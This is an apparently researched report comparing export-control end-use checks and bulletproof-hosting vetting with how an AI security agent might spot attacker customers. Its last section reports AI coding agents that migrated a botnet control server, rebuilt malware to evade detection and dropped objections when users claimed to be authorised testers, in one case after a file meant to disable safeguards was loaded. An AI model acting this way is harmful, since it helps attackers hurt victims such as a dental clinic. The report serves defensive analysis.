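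The department also attributed only four of the 123 unfavorable cases in fiscal 2024 to an unauthorised re-export or transfer, while 11 involved a lack of secure storage. So in both programmes, checks usually failed because officials could not get enough reassurance, and rarely because they had caught someone passing goods on.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

Inspection records can't be used to count the buyers who deceived inspectors. Criminal cases give some idea of how buyers do this, because investigators reconstruct what the buyer declared and who doubted it.

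In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, which makes AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The declared end user was a company in Southeast Asia, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say this company ordered the servers in its own name, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The servers contained Nvidia chips that require a licence for export to China, and the defendants did not have one.

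Super Micro's compliance staff noticed red flags, put shipments on hold and began audits as the company's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space for its servers. BIS had advised exporters in May 2025 to ask about this kind of capacity.

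The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that were already gone, for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports the prosecutors' claim that a company auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, enjoying himself at the front company's expense. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May alone.

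Some of the dummies allegedly appeared again in December, when a Commerce Department officer came for a post-shipment verification. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, and another broker had used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. The indictment also accused Sun of making false statements to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

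It is not publicly known whether the officer believed him. The Department of Justice describes the display as an "attempt to pass" the inspection and does not give the rating. The officer could not have seen the real servers, which were already in China, but may have noticed that something was wrong. Prosecutors announced the charges only about three months later, so investigators may have been suspicious before the visit. Warehouse cameras had recorded Sun and the broker preparing the dummies, and the footage became evidence against them.

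Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. His sentencing is due in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro is not a defendant. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Taiwan has separately indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, over allegedly forged export documents for AI servers (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

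The scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance staff were right to be suspicious, but people with an interest in the sales were able to overrule them. A security provider could make the same mistake by letting account managers clear flags on customers who earn them commission. Someone who earns nothing from the account should make that decision.

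### Cadence and the customer's other name

Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. In July 2025 it agreed to a $95 million penalty for exports to blacklisted parties in China that the Bureau of Industry and Security calls critical to modernising the country's nuclear weapons. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge.

One of the blacklisted parties was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the bureau had listed in February 2015 over its supercomputers. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, which they called Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

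Screening the declared name against the blacklist would not have helped at first, because the blacklist gave the university only under its real name. The best red flag was the email, but the people who had it were hiding the customer from Cadence's compliance staff. BIS subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021, six years after listing the university, and the case settled more than four years after the subpoena.

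An agent would have been in much the same position as the Chinese sales staff, since it deals with the customer's systems directly. If it finds one organisation's name on the order and another's in the server's configuration, it should report the mismatch to someone outside the sales team. Web agencies and IT contractors will often cause the same mismatch, so the report should lead to a question rather than a refusal.

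### A genuine certificate with a false promise

In March 1999 a cargo aircraft carried 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The head of the country's presidential guard had signed an end-use certificate that named its defence ministry as the end user and Burkina Faso as the final destination. Within weeks, an aircraft belonging to the arms dealer Leonid Minin had taken much of the cargo on to Liberia, which was under a United Nations arms embargo.

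The certificate would probably have passed checks for forgery, because it came from a real government official. The purchase was still suspicious because it went through a company in Gibraltar and Burkina Faso's president was close to Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia. UN investigators exposed the diversion by tracing the flights and published their findings in December 2000, about 21 months after the delivery. Burkina Faso denied the diversion.

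A visit to Ouagadougou that spring might have exposed the diversion, since the conspirators had no dummy weapons to show an inspector. But an exporter that trusts a government's signature has little reason to pay for a visit. Similarly, a security provider may be tempted to accept a letter from a well-known company confirming what a server is for. The letter is useful, but the provider should also have an agent check the server if that takes only a few minutes.

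### Avionics for Russia by way of Armenia and Cyprus

KanRus Trading Company, a small firm in Kansas, supplied and repaired aircraft electronics. Between November 2020 and February 2021, it received equipment for repair from a Russian company, including a computer processor with a sticker from the FSB, Russia's security service. KanRus's owner, Cyril Buyanovsky, and his colleague Douglas Robertson sent the equipment back with an invoice that listed Germany as the destination.

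On 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials detained a KanRus shipment to Russia and told the firm it needed a licence. Instead of getting one, the firm sent avionics to Russia through Armenia and Cyprus in May, June and July. Police arrested both men in March 2023, more than two years after the repair job, and both later pleaded guilty.

The KanRus case is unusually close to security work because it included a service. Whoever opened the Russian company's equipment could see who used it, just as an agent that logs in to a server can see what runs on it. At KanRus, the people who could see this were breaking the law. The shipping company was honest but saw only a closed box and an invoice.

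KanRus continued the trade by another route after the shipment was detained. But the detention left a record that the firm knew it needed a licence, which made its later shipments much harder to explain as a mistake.

### Honest firms that failed a check

WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes medicines for other drug companies, is the best-known example of a firm removed from the Unverified List. The bureau listed its sites in Wuxi and Shanghai in February 2022, along with 31 other Chinese organisations, because American officials had been unable to visit them. The company's shares fell by more than a fifth that day. Officials completed their checks and removed the Wuxi site in October and the Shanghai site in December.

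American officials need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to visit companies there, and the pandemic had held up visits. WuXi Biologics could not fix either problem by agreeing to a visit. The bureau had not accused it of diverting anything, but investors treated the listing as bad news about the company. In August 2023 the bureau removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the list after checking them.

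These removals are good evidence against reading "unverified" as "probably guilty", particularly where someone other than the buyer controls access. They do not give a false positive rate, because the bureau would also need to know how many of the firms still on the list are honest, and because a firm that passes a later check may have improved its conduct since it was listed.

A security provider will have unverified customers too. An agent may lack permission to list a server's running programs because the customer is hiding something, or because the contractor who set up the account followed good security practice and gave the agent the narrowest permissions possible. A provider that treated every incomplete check as a failed one would penalise its more careful customers. It could first ask for the missing permission, and record who refused it and why.

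There is even less evidence about name screening. The Commerce Department's auditors examined whether officials put the right companies on the watch list, but not how often a listed name matched the wrong company. The State Department publishes only workload figures. In fiscal 2025, its watch list had about 295,000 entries, and staff reviewed 173,514 possible matches with names on export applications. They opened a little over 390 Blue Lantern checks that year. Even if every check had begun with a name match, only about one match in 445 would have led to a check.

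The other 444 were not necessarily false matches. Some probably concerned companies the staff already knew about, and an official can refuse an application without visiting anyone. Still, name screening appears to create a great deal of work for each buyer that officials investigate in person. A provider that screened its customers against lists of known attackers could measure the problem better by recording whether each match identified the right person.

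### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in these records concerns the favorable ratings. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 25 of the 544 favorable checks on Russia and Belarus, but only to see whether the paperwork supported the rating, and nobody went back to the buyers. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined across all ratings, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system, and the specialists could not find any documents for seven of those.

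Suppose, for illustration, that buyers had deceived the officer in 5% of the favorable checks. That would add 27 bad cases to the 38 unfavorable ones, so the bureau would have caught only 58% of the bad cases among its completed visits, yet its published figures would be the same.

Nobody has measured deterrence either. A buyer who expects a visit may decide not to resell the pumps, so the checks could be valuable even if they rarely find anything. The auditors concluded that the bureau had no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance. The bureau also rejected their recommendation to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would encourage officers to rush.

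Security providers could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply. A provider could review 3,000 randomly chosen jobs. If one customer in a thousand were an attacker, the reviewers should find about three, provided they recognised them. Finding none would suggest that the true share was below about one in a thousand, again provided the reviewers could recognise an attacker. At twenty minutes per job, the review would take 1,000 hours, which is feasible for a large provider but not for the two-person firm. The reviewers would also be looking at the systems of thousands of people nobody suspects, so they should see only what the agent had already seen while doing the job.

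A random review still misses attackers who hide well. The provider could estimate how many it misses by setting up its own servers with control software on them, ordering a hardening job under an invented name, and counting how often its agents raise a flag. A similar test would be impractical for BIS, which would have to set up fake factories around the world to test its officers.

### What an agent can check and an inspector cannot

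An agent can check every customer because it is already logged in to their machines, and listing the running programs on each one takes almost no extra work. If the hypothetical provider with 100,000 jobs instead checked them as rarely as BIS checks exports to China and Hong Kong, it would examine about seven. A random sample of that size would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 100 harmful jobs.

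An agent can also inspect without notice. The Super Micro conspirators had time to move stickers with a hair dryer because they knew an inspector was coming. An agent that returns at irregular times to install updates gives an attacker less chance to prepare, and it can compare what it finds on each visit with the last. Most importantly, it can see what the machine is doing. An inspector in a data centre sees a rack of servers, which looks the same whether they host a dentist's booking site or send instructions to several hundred hacked computers.

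A dummy server would also be less useful against an agent than against an inspector. The conspirators could show an inspector replicas because they already had the real servers in China. An attacker who gives the agent a harmless decoy gets a hardened decoy, while the real control server stays unpatched. However, the attacker can copy the decoy's disk once the agent has finished, start a new server from the copy and install the control software there.

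The attacker can also hide things on the real server. An agent usually learns which programs are running by querying the operating system, and an attacker with administrator rights can alter the operating system to leave some out. If the server is in a cloud account, the provider could copy its disk and examine the copy on another machine, without relying on what the server's operating system reports. But that would miss programs held only in memory, and it would expose far more of an honest customer's data than a list of running programs would. Signs of tampering would be good evidence that somebody is hiding something, though on a hacked server that would be the intruder rather than the customer.

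An inspector has other advantages over an agent. An officer who visits the juice factory can see whether it has fruit, workers and delivery lorries, and can ask the foreman a question the owner did not expect. The officer can also discover that an address is an empty office, or that a building lacks the power supply for the servers it is supposed to hold. Embassy staff can ask the local authorities about the company. An agent patching a supposed online shop can confirm that the software works and the pages load, but it cannot tell whether the shop has a stockroom.

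## Hosting and network-protection companies with attackers as customers

Hosting companies have long been in much the same position as the provider of a security agent. They keep customers' machines running, usually without knowing what the machines are for, and some are used to attack other people. Companies that protect websites from attack have the same problem. Most of these companies would rather not have attackers as customers, but a few hosts have made a business of serving them.

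### How bulletproof hosting works

A "bulletproof" host knowingly rents servers and addresses to criminals and keeps them online when victims or the police complain. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, adds that some of these hosts demand a lot of paperwork before they will consider a takedown request.

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, so other companies could refuse all traffic from them. Many then began renting capacity from ordinary hosting companies and reselling it, so blocking those companies' networks also cut off their legitimate customers.

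In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how hard it was to become a reseller. They applied to two ordinary hosting companies under a false name and address, with a working phone number and a new website. One company sent a text message to check the number, and the other phoned, mostly to make a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers in the United States and Europe for $79 and $215 a month. A Russian bulletproof host was more careful, asking how they had heard of it and why they didn't speak Russian. It returned their bitcoin payment because it suspected they were researchers.

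MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica, offered servers from legitimate hosts without needing to become a reseller. Dutch and Thai police seized its own servers in May 2018, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than seven years of its records. MaxiDed ran a marketplace where outside merchants advertised the legitimate hosts' servers and selected the kinds of abuse they would tolerate. A merchant bought the server from the real host only after a customer had paid. The servers came from 394 legitimate hosting companies, most of which probably saw an ordinary retail purchase.

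MaxiDed also did maintenance for an extra charge. Its staff reinstalled a server's operating system for a customer who explained that he had been running command and control on it and that this might be causing complaints. A security agent could now do such jobs cheaply without anyone telling it what the server was for.

That saving on maintenance could help such a business stay viable. Noroozian and colleagues estimate that MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and made a profit of well under $280,000, so even a small rise in its costs might have made it unsustainable.

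### Finding criminal hosts from outside

Alrwais and colleagues also tried to find criminal hosting inside legitimate networks. When a hosting company assigns a block of addresses to a reseller, it is supposed to record this in Whois, a public register of who holds which addresses. The researchers took 25 copies of the register between December 2015 and August 2016 and combined them with records of which domain names had pointed to which addresses. They described each block by 14 features, such as its age, how many of its addresses were in use and how quickly the domains on it changed, and trained a classifier to tell criminal blocks from clean ones.

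The classifier's criminal examples were 891 blocks that Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, had linked to criminals. Its clean examples were 818 blocks belonging to large hosting companies, though some of these blocks probably contained abuse. The researchers trained the classifier on four-fifths of the blocks and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been tested. It caught 98% of the criminal blocks, and 1.5% of its flags were wrong.

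The classifier did much worse on blocks from other sources. The researchers had spent $1,155 on hosting from criminals, which gave them addresses in 21 blocks, and the classifier flagged only a third of those blocks. It may have been right not to flag some of the others, because a criminal might rent one address in an otherwise clean block. One of the 21 belonged to Amazon. The classifier also flagged 48 of 112 supposedly clean blocks, all held by one cloud company since 1997.

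False positives make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when fewer of the blocks it checks are criminal. About half the training examples were criminal, but when the researchers ran the classifier on roughly 200,000 blocks across the internet, it flagged only 10% of them. If it wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean blocks, as it had in the first test, about 15% of those flags would be wrong. The researchers found one mistake among 20 flagged blocks that they could judge by hand, but that sample is too small to show whether the share of wrong flags is closer to 1.5% or 15%.

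Detection was also slow. The classifier took an average of 130 days to detect the blocks it first caught after the opening snapshot. The blocks that hosts withdrew had lasted only 120 days on average, so many attackers would have moved before anyone flagged them.

MaxiDed's seized records exposed a more basic weakness in the 2017 method, which depends on the register showing that a host has assigned addresses to someone else. Noroozian and colleagues sampled ten servers sold for abuse at each of 22 reputable hosts and found such an entry in only 24% of cases, so the method would have missed most of them. The records are better evidence than a blocklist because they show what MaxiDed sold and to whom, but they cover one company and end in 2018. More recent work, such as the 2026 scans by Alam and colleagues, has looked for individual control servers instead of the businesses renting them out.

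A security provider could look up a customer's addresses in Whois in a few seconds, but a clean result would be weak evidence, since the lookup would have come back clean for most of MaxiDed's customers.

### What the sanctioned hosts knew

In 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on several bulletproof hosts. No court has tested the accusations, but the announcements describe companies that knew a good deal about their customers.

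According to Intel 471's *Zservers*, the US government says that in 2023 a Lebanese company complained to Zservers, a Russian host sanctioned in February, that a machine on the host's network had taken part in a LockBit ransomware attack. One administrator allegedly told another to change the customer's IP address, then assured the Lebanese company that the old address was cut off. The customer continued operating from the new one. The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination* identifies the two administrators as Alexander Mishin and Aleksandr Bolshakov.

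In July, the American government sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company based in St. Petersburg. Its customers allegedly included Blacksprut, a Russian drug market, as well as ransomware groups and operators of password-stealing malware. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* alleges that Aeza's technical director oversaw putting Blacksprut on the company's servers, and notes that Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's owners for hosting the market. The announcement gives less detail about what Aeza knew of its malware customers.

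Media Land followed in November. Krebs on Security (2019) described how its general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, had sold bulletproof hosting on criminal forums for years under the name Yalishanda and several others. One advertisement offered servers for botnets (networks of hacked computers) but banned outgoing email spam, presumably because spam quickly attracts complaints. The Record reports that another employee allegedly collected payments and coordinated services with cybercriminals.

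These companies allegedly knew how their customers would use their services, so they did not need better end-use verification. An honest security provider is more like the ordinary hosts that supplied such businesses. In July 2026 the U.S. government sanctioned First VPN Service, which rented infrastructure to ransomware groups, and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* says that Rashevskyi used false identities to buy capacity from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of earlier abuse complaints. The Treasury did not sanction those suppliers.

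According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aeza kept operating after it was sanctioned by using a new British front company, Hypercore, until the United States and Britain sanctioned that company too in November 2025. They also sanctioned Aeza's new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. Recorded Future found that Stark Industries, a host the European Union sanctioned in May 2025, had begun moving its network to other companies before the sanctions were announced. Zservers suffered more direct damage because Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the day after it was sanctioned.

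These name changes create a legal risk for American security providers. Liability under export law mostly depends on what an exporter knew, but the Treasury can impose civil penalties for breaking sanctions without showing that a company knew whom it was serving. The ban also covers any business at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if the business isn't on a sanctions list. An American provider could break the law by patching one server for an unlisted Aeza subsidiary, perhaps through a contractor who had never heard of Aeza. Screening the contractor's name would not reveal the subsidiary, so the provider has a good reason to ask who owns the business using the server.

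### The November 2025 guidance on vetting and blocking

CISA and its partners published their guidance on the day of the Media Land sanctions. They wrote it for internet service providers and network defenders, but much of it would suit a security provider.

Companies are advised to verify a new customer's identity, company details and bank account, for example by asking for a one-cent payment. Another suggested check is to have the customer send a verification code to the company. Usually the company sends the code to the customer, and bulletproof hosts pass that check with email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them.

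This clever check takes an honest customer about a minute. It might not have stopped Alrwais and colleagues, whose invented reseller had a working phone. A bank payment would probably have been harder for them, though a criminal with a front company could make one.

The agencies are just as concerned about harm to legitimate users, so they warn against blocking an entire network when attackers may occupy only a small part of it. Blocking the network may also achieve little, because a bulletproof host can get a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. The agencies recommend using the narrowest effective block, recording the reason for it, and giving people a quick way to ask why they are blocked.

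The agencies also want companies to review their lists regularly and remove addresses that have passed to legitimate users. This matters for security agents because hosts reuse addresses. A dentist who rents a server today may receive an address that an attacker used last month, and a provider that never deletes old matches would flag the dentist. For networks with persistent abuse, the agencies suggest blocking the malicious addresses for a set time, such as 90 days, then asking the operator to confirm that the abusive customers have gone. A provider could similarly let a suspended customer return with evidence instead of keeping the flag permanently.

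The agencies do not estimate how often any of these measures catches a criminal or blocks an innocent person. They say filtering could push criminals towards legitimate hosts, which respond to complaints and takedown requests. That would help victims, but it would also put more attackers among the ordinary customers that security providers want to serve.

Adoption of good practice is another problem. *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023) points out that it is voluntary for hosts and that they vary considerably in how they deal with abuse. Researchers have responded by comparing how well hosts curb abuse, which gives a careless host some reason to improve. They could not easily compare security providers this way, because an attack server's address reveals its host but not which provider patched it.

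### Cloudflare and the case for serving everyone

Cloudflare's best-known service resembles hardening more than hosting does. When a website uses it, visitors' requests go first to Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and passes the rest to the site's own server. The service can absorb a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic until nobody else can reach it. It also hides the server's address. *Bad Gateway*, by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, explains that a vulnerable site can be knocked offline if it is refused this protection.

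Attackers have also used Cloudflare to protect their own websites. The hacking group LulzSec did so in 2011 while it was publishing stolen data. Many "booter" sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks, have used it because their rivals attack them.

In August 2022, Cloudflare defended protecting disliked customers by comparing its security services to a telephone company or a fire brigade, which serve people whatever their opinions. It argued that a company this far from the content should leave decisions about that content to others, such as courts. If Cloudflare withdraws protection, the content stays on the site's server, but whoever is flooding the site with traffic decides whether the public can read it. Cloudflare also feared setting a precedent. It said that after it dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019, authoritarian governments stepped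 up their demands for it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justification.

Three days after publishing this, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment, because it believed there was an immediate threat to human life. Other companies helped the forum get back online within weeks.

Critics reply that protection is a substantial service and that Cloudflare chooses to sell it. They add that when Cloudflare protects booters, it protects people whose attacks drive other websites to buy protection. Spamhaus complained in 2024 that about a tenth of the domains on its blocklist used Cloudflare. Cloudflare passes complaints on to the site's host, which does little good when the host is bulletproof, and passing them to the site's owner can endanger the person who complained. In 2017, after reports that the Daily Stormer's supporters had harassed people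 who complained about the site, Cloudflare began letting people report threatening sites anonymously.

Courts have reached different conclusions about Cloudflare's liability for its customers' sites, though in cases about copyright rather than computer attacks. In 2021 a federal judge in California rejected a claim against Cloudflare by two wedding-dress makers whose photographs had appeared on counterfeiters' sites, finding that the company's services had not materially contributed to the infringement. He left open whether Cloudflare might be liable if hiding a site's address made it harder to complain to the host, but Cloudflare told complainants who the host was. In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered Cloudflare to pay Japanese publishers about 500 million yen over pirated manga on sites it had kept serving after the publishers complained. The publishers said the court also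 considered Cloudflare's failure to verify its customers' identities.

Neither ruling decides whether a company may patch a control server, but both judges cared about what Cloudflare did after someone complained. A provider that continued a job after its agent found control software would be in a weaker legal position than one that had no warning.

Cloudflare's argument is persuasive when people want a site removed for what it publishes, but much less so for a command-and-control server, because a provider can object to what the server does to several hundred other computers without judging anyone's opinions. Cloudflare recognises a similar difference when it puts warning pages in front of phishing sites. A security provider should probably also separate decisions about content from decisions about attacks. If it tells its agent to look for "harmful" customers, the agent may flag an unpleasant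 forum that attacks nobody. An instruction to look for signs that a customer's machine controls other people's computers is narrower and easier to check.

### What an agent sees and a host does not

The fire brigade comparison also works less well for an AI agent, because the agent works inside the customer's systems. People would expect firefighters who found a prisoner in the cellar to tell someone. A host that rents out a server usually sees its traffic, its payments and any complaints, but doesn't log in. Most of the 394 hosts that supplied MaxiDed could truthfully say they did not know what their customers were doing. A provider would find it harder to claim ignorance if its agent had listed the programs running on those servers.

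But the host has evidence from victims' complaints that a provider will rarely receive. A victim can look up which company hosts the address attacking them, but nothing in the traffic shows that the provider's agent patched the machine. The provider could ask customers to forward abuse complaints, though an attacker would not forward them. Asking the host directly would be more reliable if the contract allows it.

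Complaints are also least likely to reveal the servers that attackers most want to protect. Alrwais and colleagues describe bulletproof services that put layers of proxies, machines that only relay traffic, in front of their important servers. Most of MaxiDed's customers took short leases and treated their servers as disposable, so they had little reason to pay for hardening. An attacker has more reason to harden the server behind the proxies, because it holds the stolen data and the list of compromised machines. Victims see only the proxies, so the company hosting the server behind them may receive no complaints, and an agent hired to maintain that server may be the first outsider to see what it does.

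If the agent finds something, the provider should check who the host is before reporting to it. An ordinary host can preserve evidence and disconnect the machine. But Zservers, if the American account is right, responded to a victim's complaint by moving the attacker to a new address. If the host has a reputation for ignoring abuse, or is new and has taken over addresses from a sanctioned company, the provider should report to the police or a national response team instead.

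## Recorded cases of AI agents working on attackers' own systems

Hosting companies seldom see inside their customers' servers, but an AI agent that works there often leaves a record of what it saw. Command-line coding agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, save session logs on the machine where they run. A log typically contains the user's requests, the agent's commands and its replies. Researchers have recovered logs from several attackers, and model developers publish accounts of misuse they have found on their services.

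These records show that attackers already use agents to set up, run and repair their own servers. They contain no clear example of an agent hardening one.

### Moving a botnet's control server

The fullest account is Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, an analysis of 200 Gemini CLI sessions run by a Russian-speaking attacker known as bandcampro from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its database. The computers connected to the attacker's control server through Cloudflare's network. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the connections, so the attacker decided to move to a new server with a different design.

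On 23 March the attacker had the agent write a short guide to the old system, then opened a new session and told it to study the move. The agent packaged the server's code, installed it on a rented virtual server, started it and connected it to Cloudflare. Two errors blocked requests, and the agent fixed both without help.

The six minutes in the title run from 12:42 UTC, when the attacker gave the instruction, to 12:48, when the new server was running. At 14:20 the attacker came back from a break, and the agent reported that no compromised machines had connected. By 15:12 the agent had found that Cloudflare was splitting traffic between the old and new servers, and it told the attacker to shut down the old one. At 15:22 it confirmed that all the machines were back. The whole move took two hours and forty minutes. Trend Micro's figure of ten minutes for the repair covers only the time after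 the diagnosis.

That is still quick for one person with a small botnet. Security software had been cutting off the attacker's connection to the clinic's computers, and the agent restored it, which left the clinic worse off.

The attacker gave orders in ordinary Russian, and the agent wrote all the code and ran all the commands. Trend Micro also credits the agent with 80% of the design and 90% of the troubleshooting, but does not explain how it measured either. The attacker wrote 11% of the text in the logs, which Trend Micro reports as 11% of the work. The agent wrote the rest, about eight times as much, though Trend Micro puts the ratio at twelve. Agents are wordy, so neither ratio is a good measure of who did the work.

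The agent also made 59 unsolicited suggestions. Trend Micro attributes them to the logs as a whole in one passage and to the migration session alone in another. Over 200 sessions, that would be one suggestion every three or four sessions. If they all came during the migration, the agent made one about every three minutes, which would make it much more proactive.

### What the agent refused

The attacker once asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself and infect as many machines as possible. The agent refused to write it, even for a test network. In the logs, the attacker switched to another task when they could not get around a refusal. On several other occasions, the agent refused to do a task itself but suggested how the attacker could do it by hand.

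The agent did not also refuse to run the control server, although the server harmed the clinic and the self-spreading program never existed. A request for a self-spreading program sounds dangerous no matter who makes it, whereas starting a web server is ordinary work. However, the attacker had also loaded a file of standing instructions designed to switch off the model's safeguards, so the logs cannot show what the agent would have done without it.

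The agent had unusually clear evidence that it was helping an attacker. It had read a guide that explained how to infect new machines, and it could list the connected computers, including a doctor's PC and one at the front desk. An agent sent to patch the rented server might see only a running program with an unfamiliar name. The case therefore shows an agent helping an attacker despite plentiful evidence, but it is less informative about whether an agent could recognise an attacker from a few faint signs.

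It also shows that some of those signs may exist only in memory. The control program kept its list of compromised machines there, so a copy of the server's disk would not have included the list, but the agent could get it by querying the running program.

### Ordinary maintenance for attackers

Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, has studied logs from many attackers. One was a Turkish-speaking operator who broke into other people's file-sharing programs, mostly through default passwords, and used their machines to mine cryptocurrency. The operation had 582 machines connected at its peak. The operator gave an agent the login details for a server and asked it to find out why a login had failed to renew automatically. In other sessions the agent inspected services, changed code and scheduled jobs.

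This is the closest recorded match to the job on the rented server, because any small business might have asked for the same repairs. Talos found nothing in the conversations directly connecting the agent to the mining tools. Talos does not say whether those tools were on the machines the agent repaired, so the agent may have had nothing suspicious to see.

An agent that notices something suspicious can still accept a poor explanation. Talos describes an operator who used an AI agent to build and run a bulk email system, which sent messages to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The agent objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company named in the emails. The operator replied that they were former users of the company's own site. The agent withdrew its objection and offered its own explanation for why the lists carried the names of other businesses.

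Public records would have cast doubt on the operator's story, since people had complained between 2009 and 2011 that the same site harvested its users' address books. The agent raised the right question but accepted the customer's unsupported one-sentence answer. Under American export guidance, by contrast, an exporter should reconsider everything it has learned before accepting an explanation for a red flag.

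In a third operation that Talos studied, a user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network had an agent build a tool for denial-of-service attacks. The user then asked for help because machines were not connecting properly. The agent began to object as the number of connected Android televisions grew towards 2,000, but by then most of the work was done and the basic tool already worked. The agent kept objecting, while the user insisted that the televisions were all virtual test machines.

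### Cases from Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, the attackers used Claude on their own systems as well as against victims.

The most elaborate case was a Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. Its automated workflows used Claude to choose and register domains, configure the servers that sent phishing emails, and watch the control channels for newly compromised machines. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Like hardening a server, rebuilding malware protects an operation from defenders, but a provider would find the rebuilding far easier to recognise as harmful.

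Two French-speaking operators had Claude build services around stolen data. One developed a shop for stolen payment cards on a domain that imitated the French national police. The other, a political activist, made a search engine for leaked personal records and published it on anonymous dark-web sites, where people could look up members of a political movement by name. An agent maintaining either service would have encountered stolen records throughout its work.

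A system's purpose is harder to see when the information it contains is public. A group in China ran thirteen agents on a schedule, including while its members were away, to collect material such as American military contract notices from open websites. Someone who saw only the crawlers might have taken them for market research, but the summaries were written in the style of intelligence reports.

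Anthropic also found a consultant in Mali using Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards, and the consultant had Claude remove a warrant requirement from the part that wrote reports on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the system, which runs on the agency's own computers with its own AI models. It needs nothing further from Anthropic, unlike a hardened server, which needs new patches.

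### Attacks on victims

In most published cases, the agent broke into other people's computers. These cases are less relevant here because the agent did harm by attacking the victim rather than by maintaining the attacker's own machines.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were carrying out defensive tests. They used it to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it has investigated since has adopted the same approach.

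Less skilled people have done something similar. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often made only vague requests and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the code. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* adds that the attacker presented the work as authorised testing.

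The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code to help run an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) covers the theft of data from four organisations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google researchers found attackers whose agents planned, built and carried out a mass password theft in under six hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a continuing move from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

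The table separates work on the operator's own systems from work on victims' systems. "None reported" means the published account mentions no cover story.

| Operation | Systems the agent worked on | What the agent could see | What the user claimed | What exposed the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic botnet (Trend Micro) | Both | Infection guide and list of compromised machines | To be an authorised tester | Session logs, from a source Trend Micro does not name |
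| Cryptocurrency mining (Cisco Talos) | Operator's own | Services, code and logins | None reported | Logs left exposed |
| Bulk email (Cisco Talos) | Operator's own | Address lists named after other businesses | That the recipients were former users | Logs left exposed |
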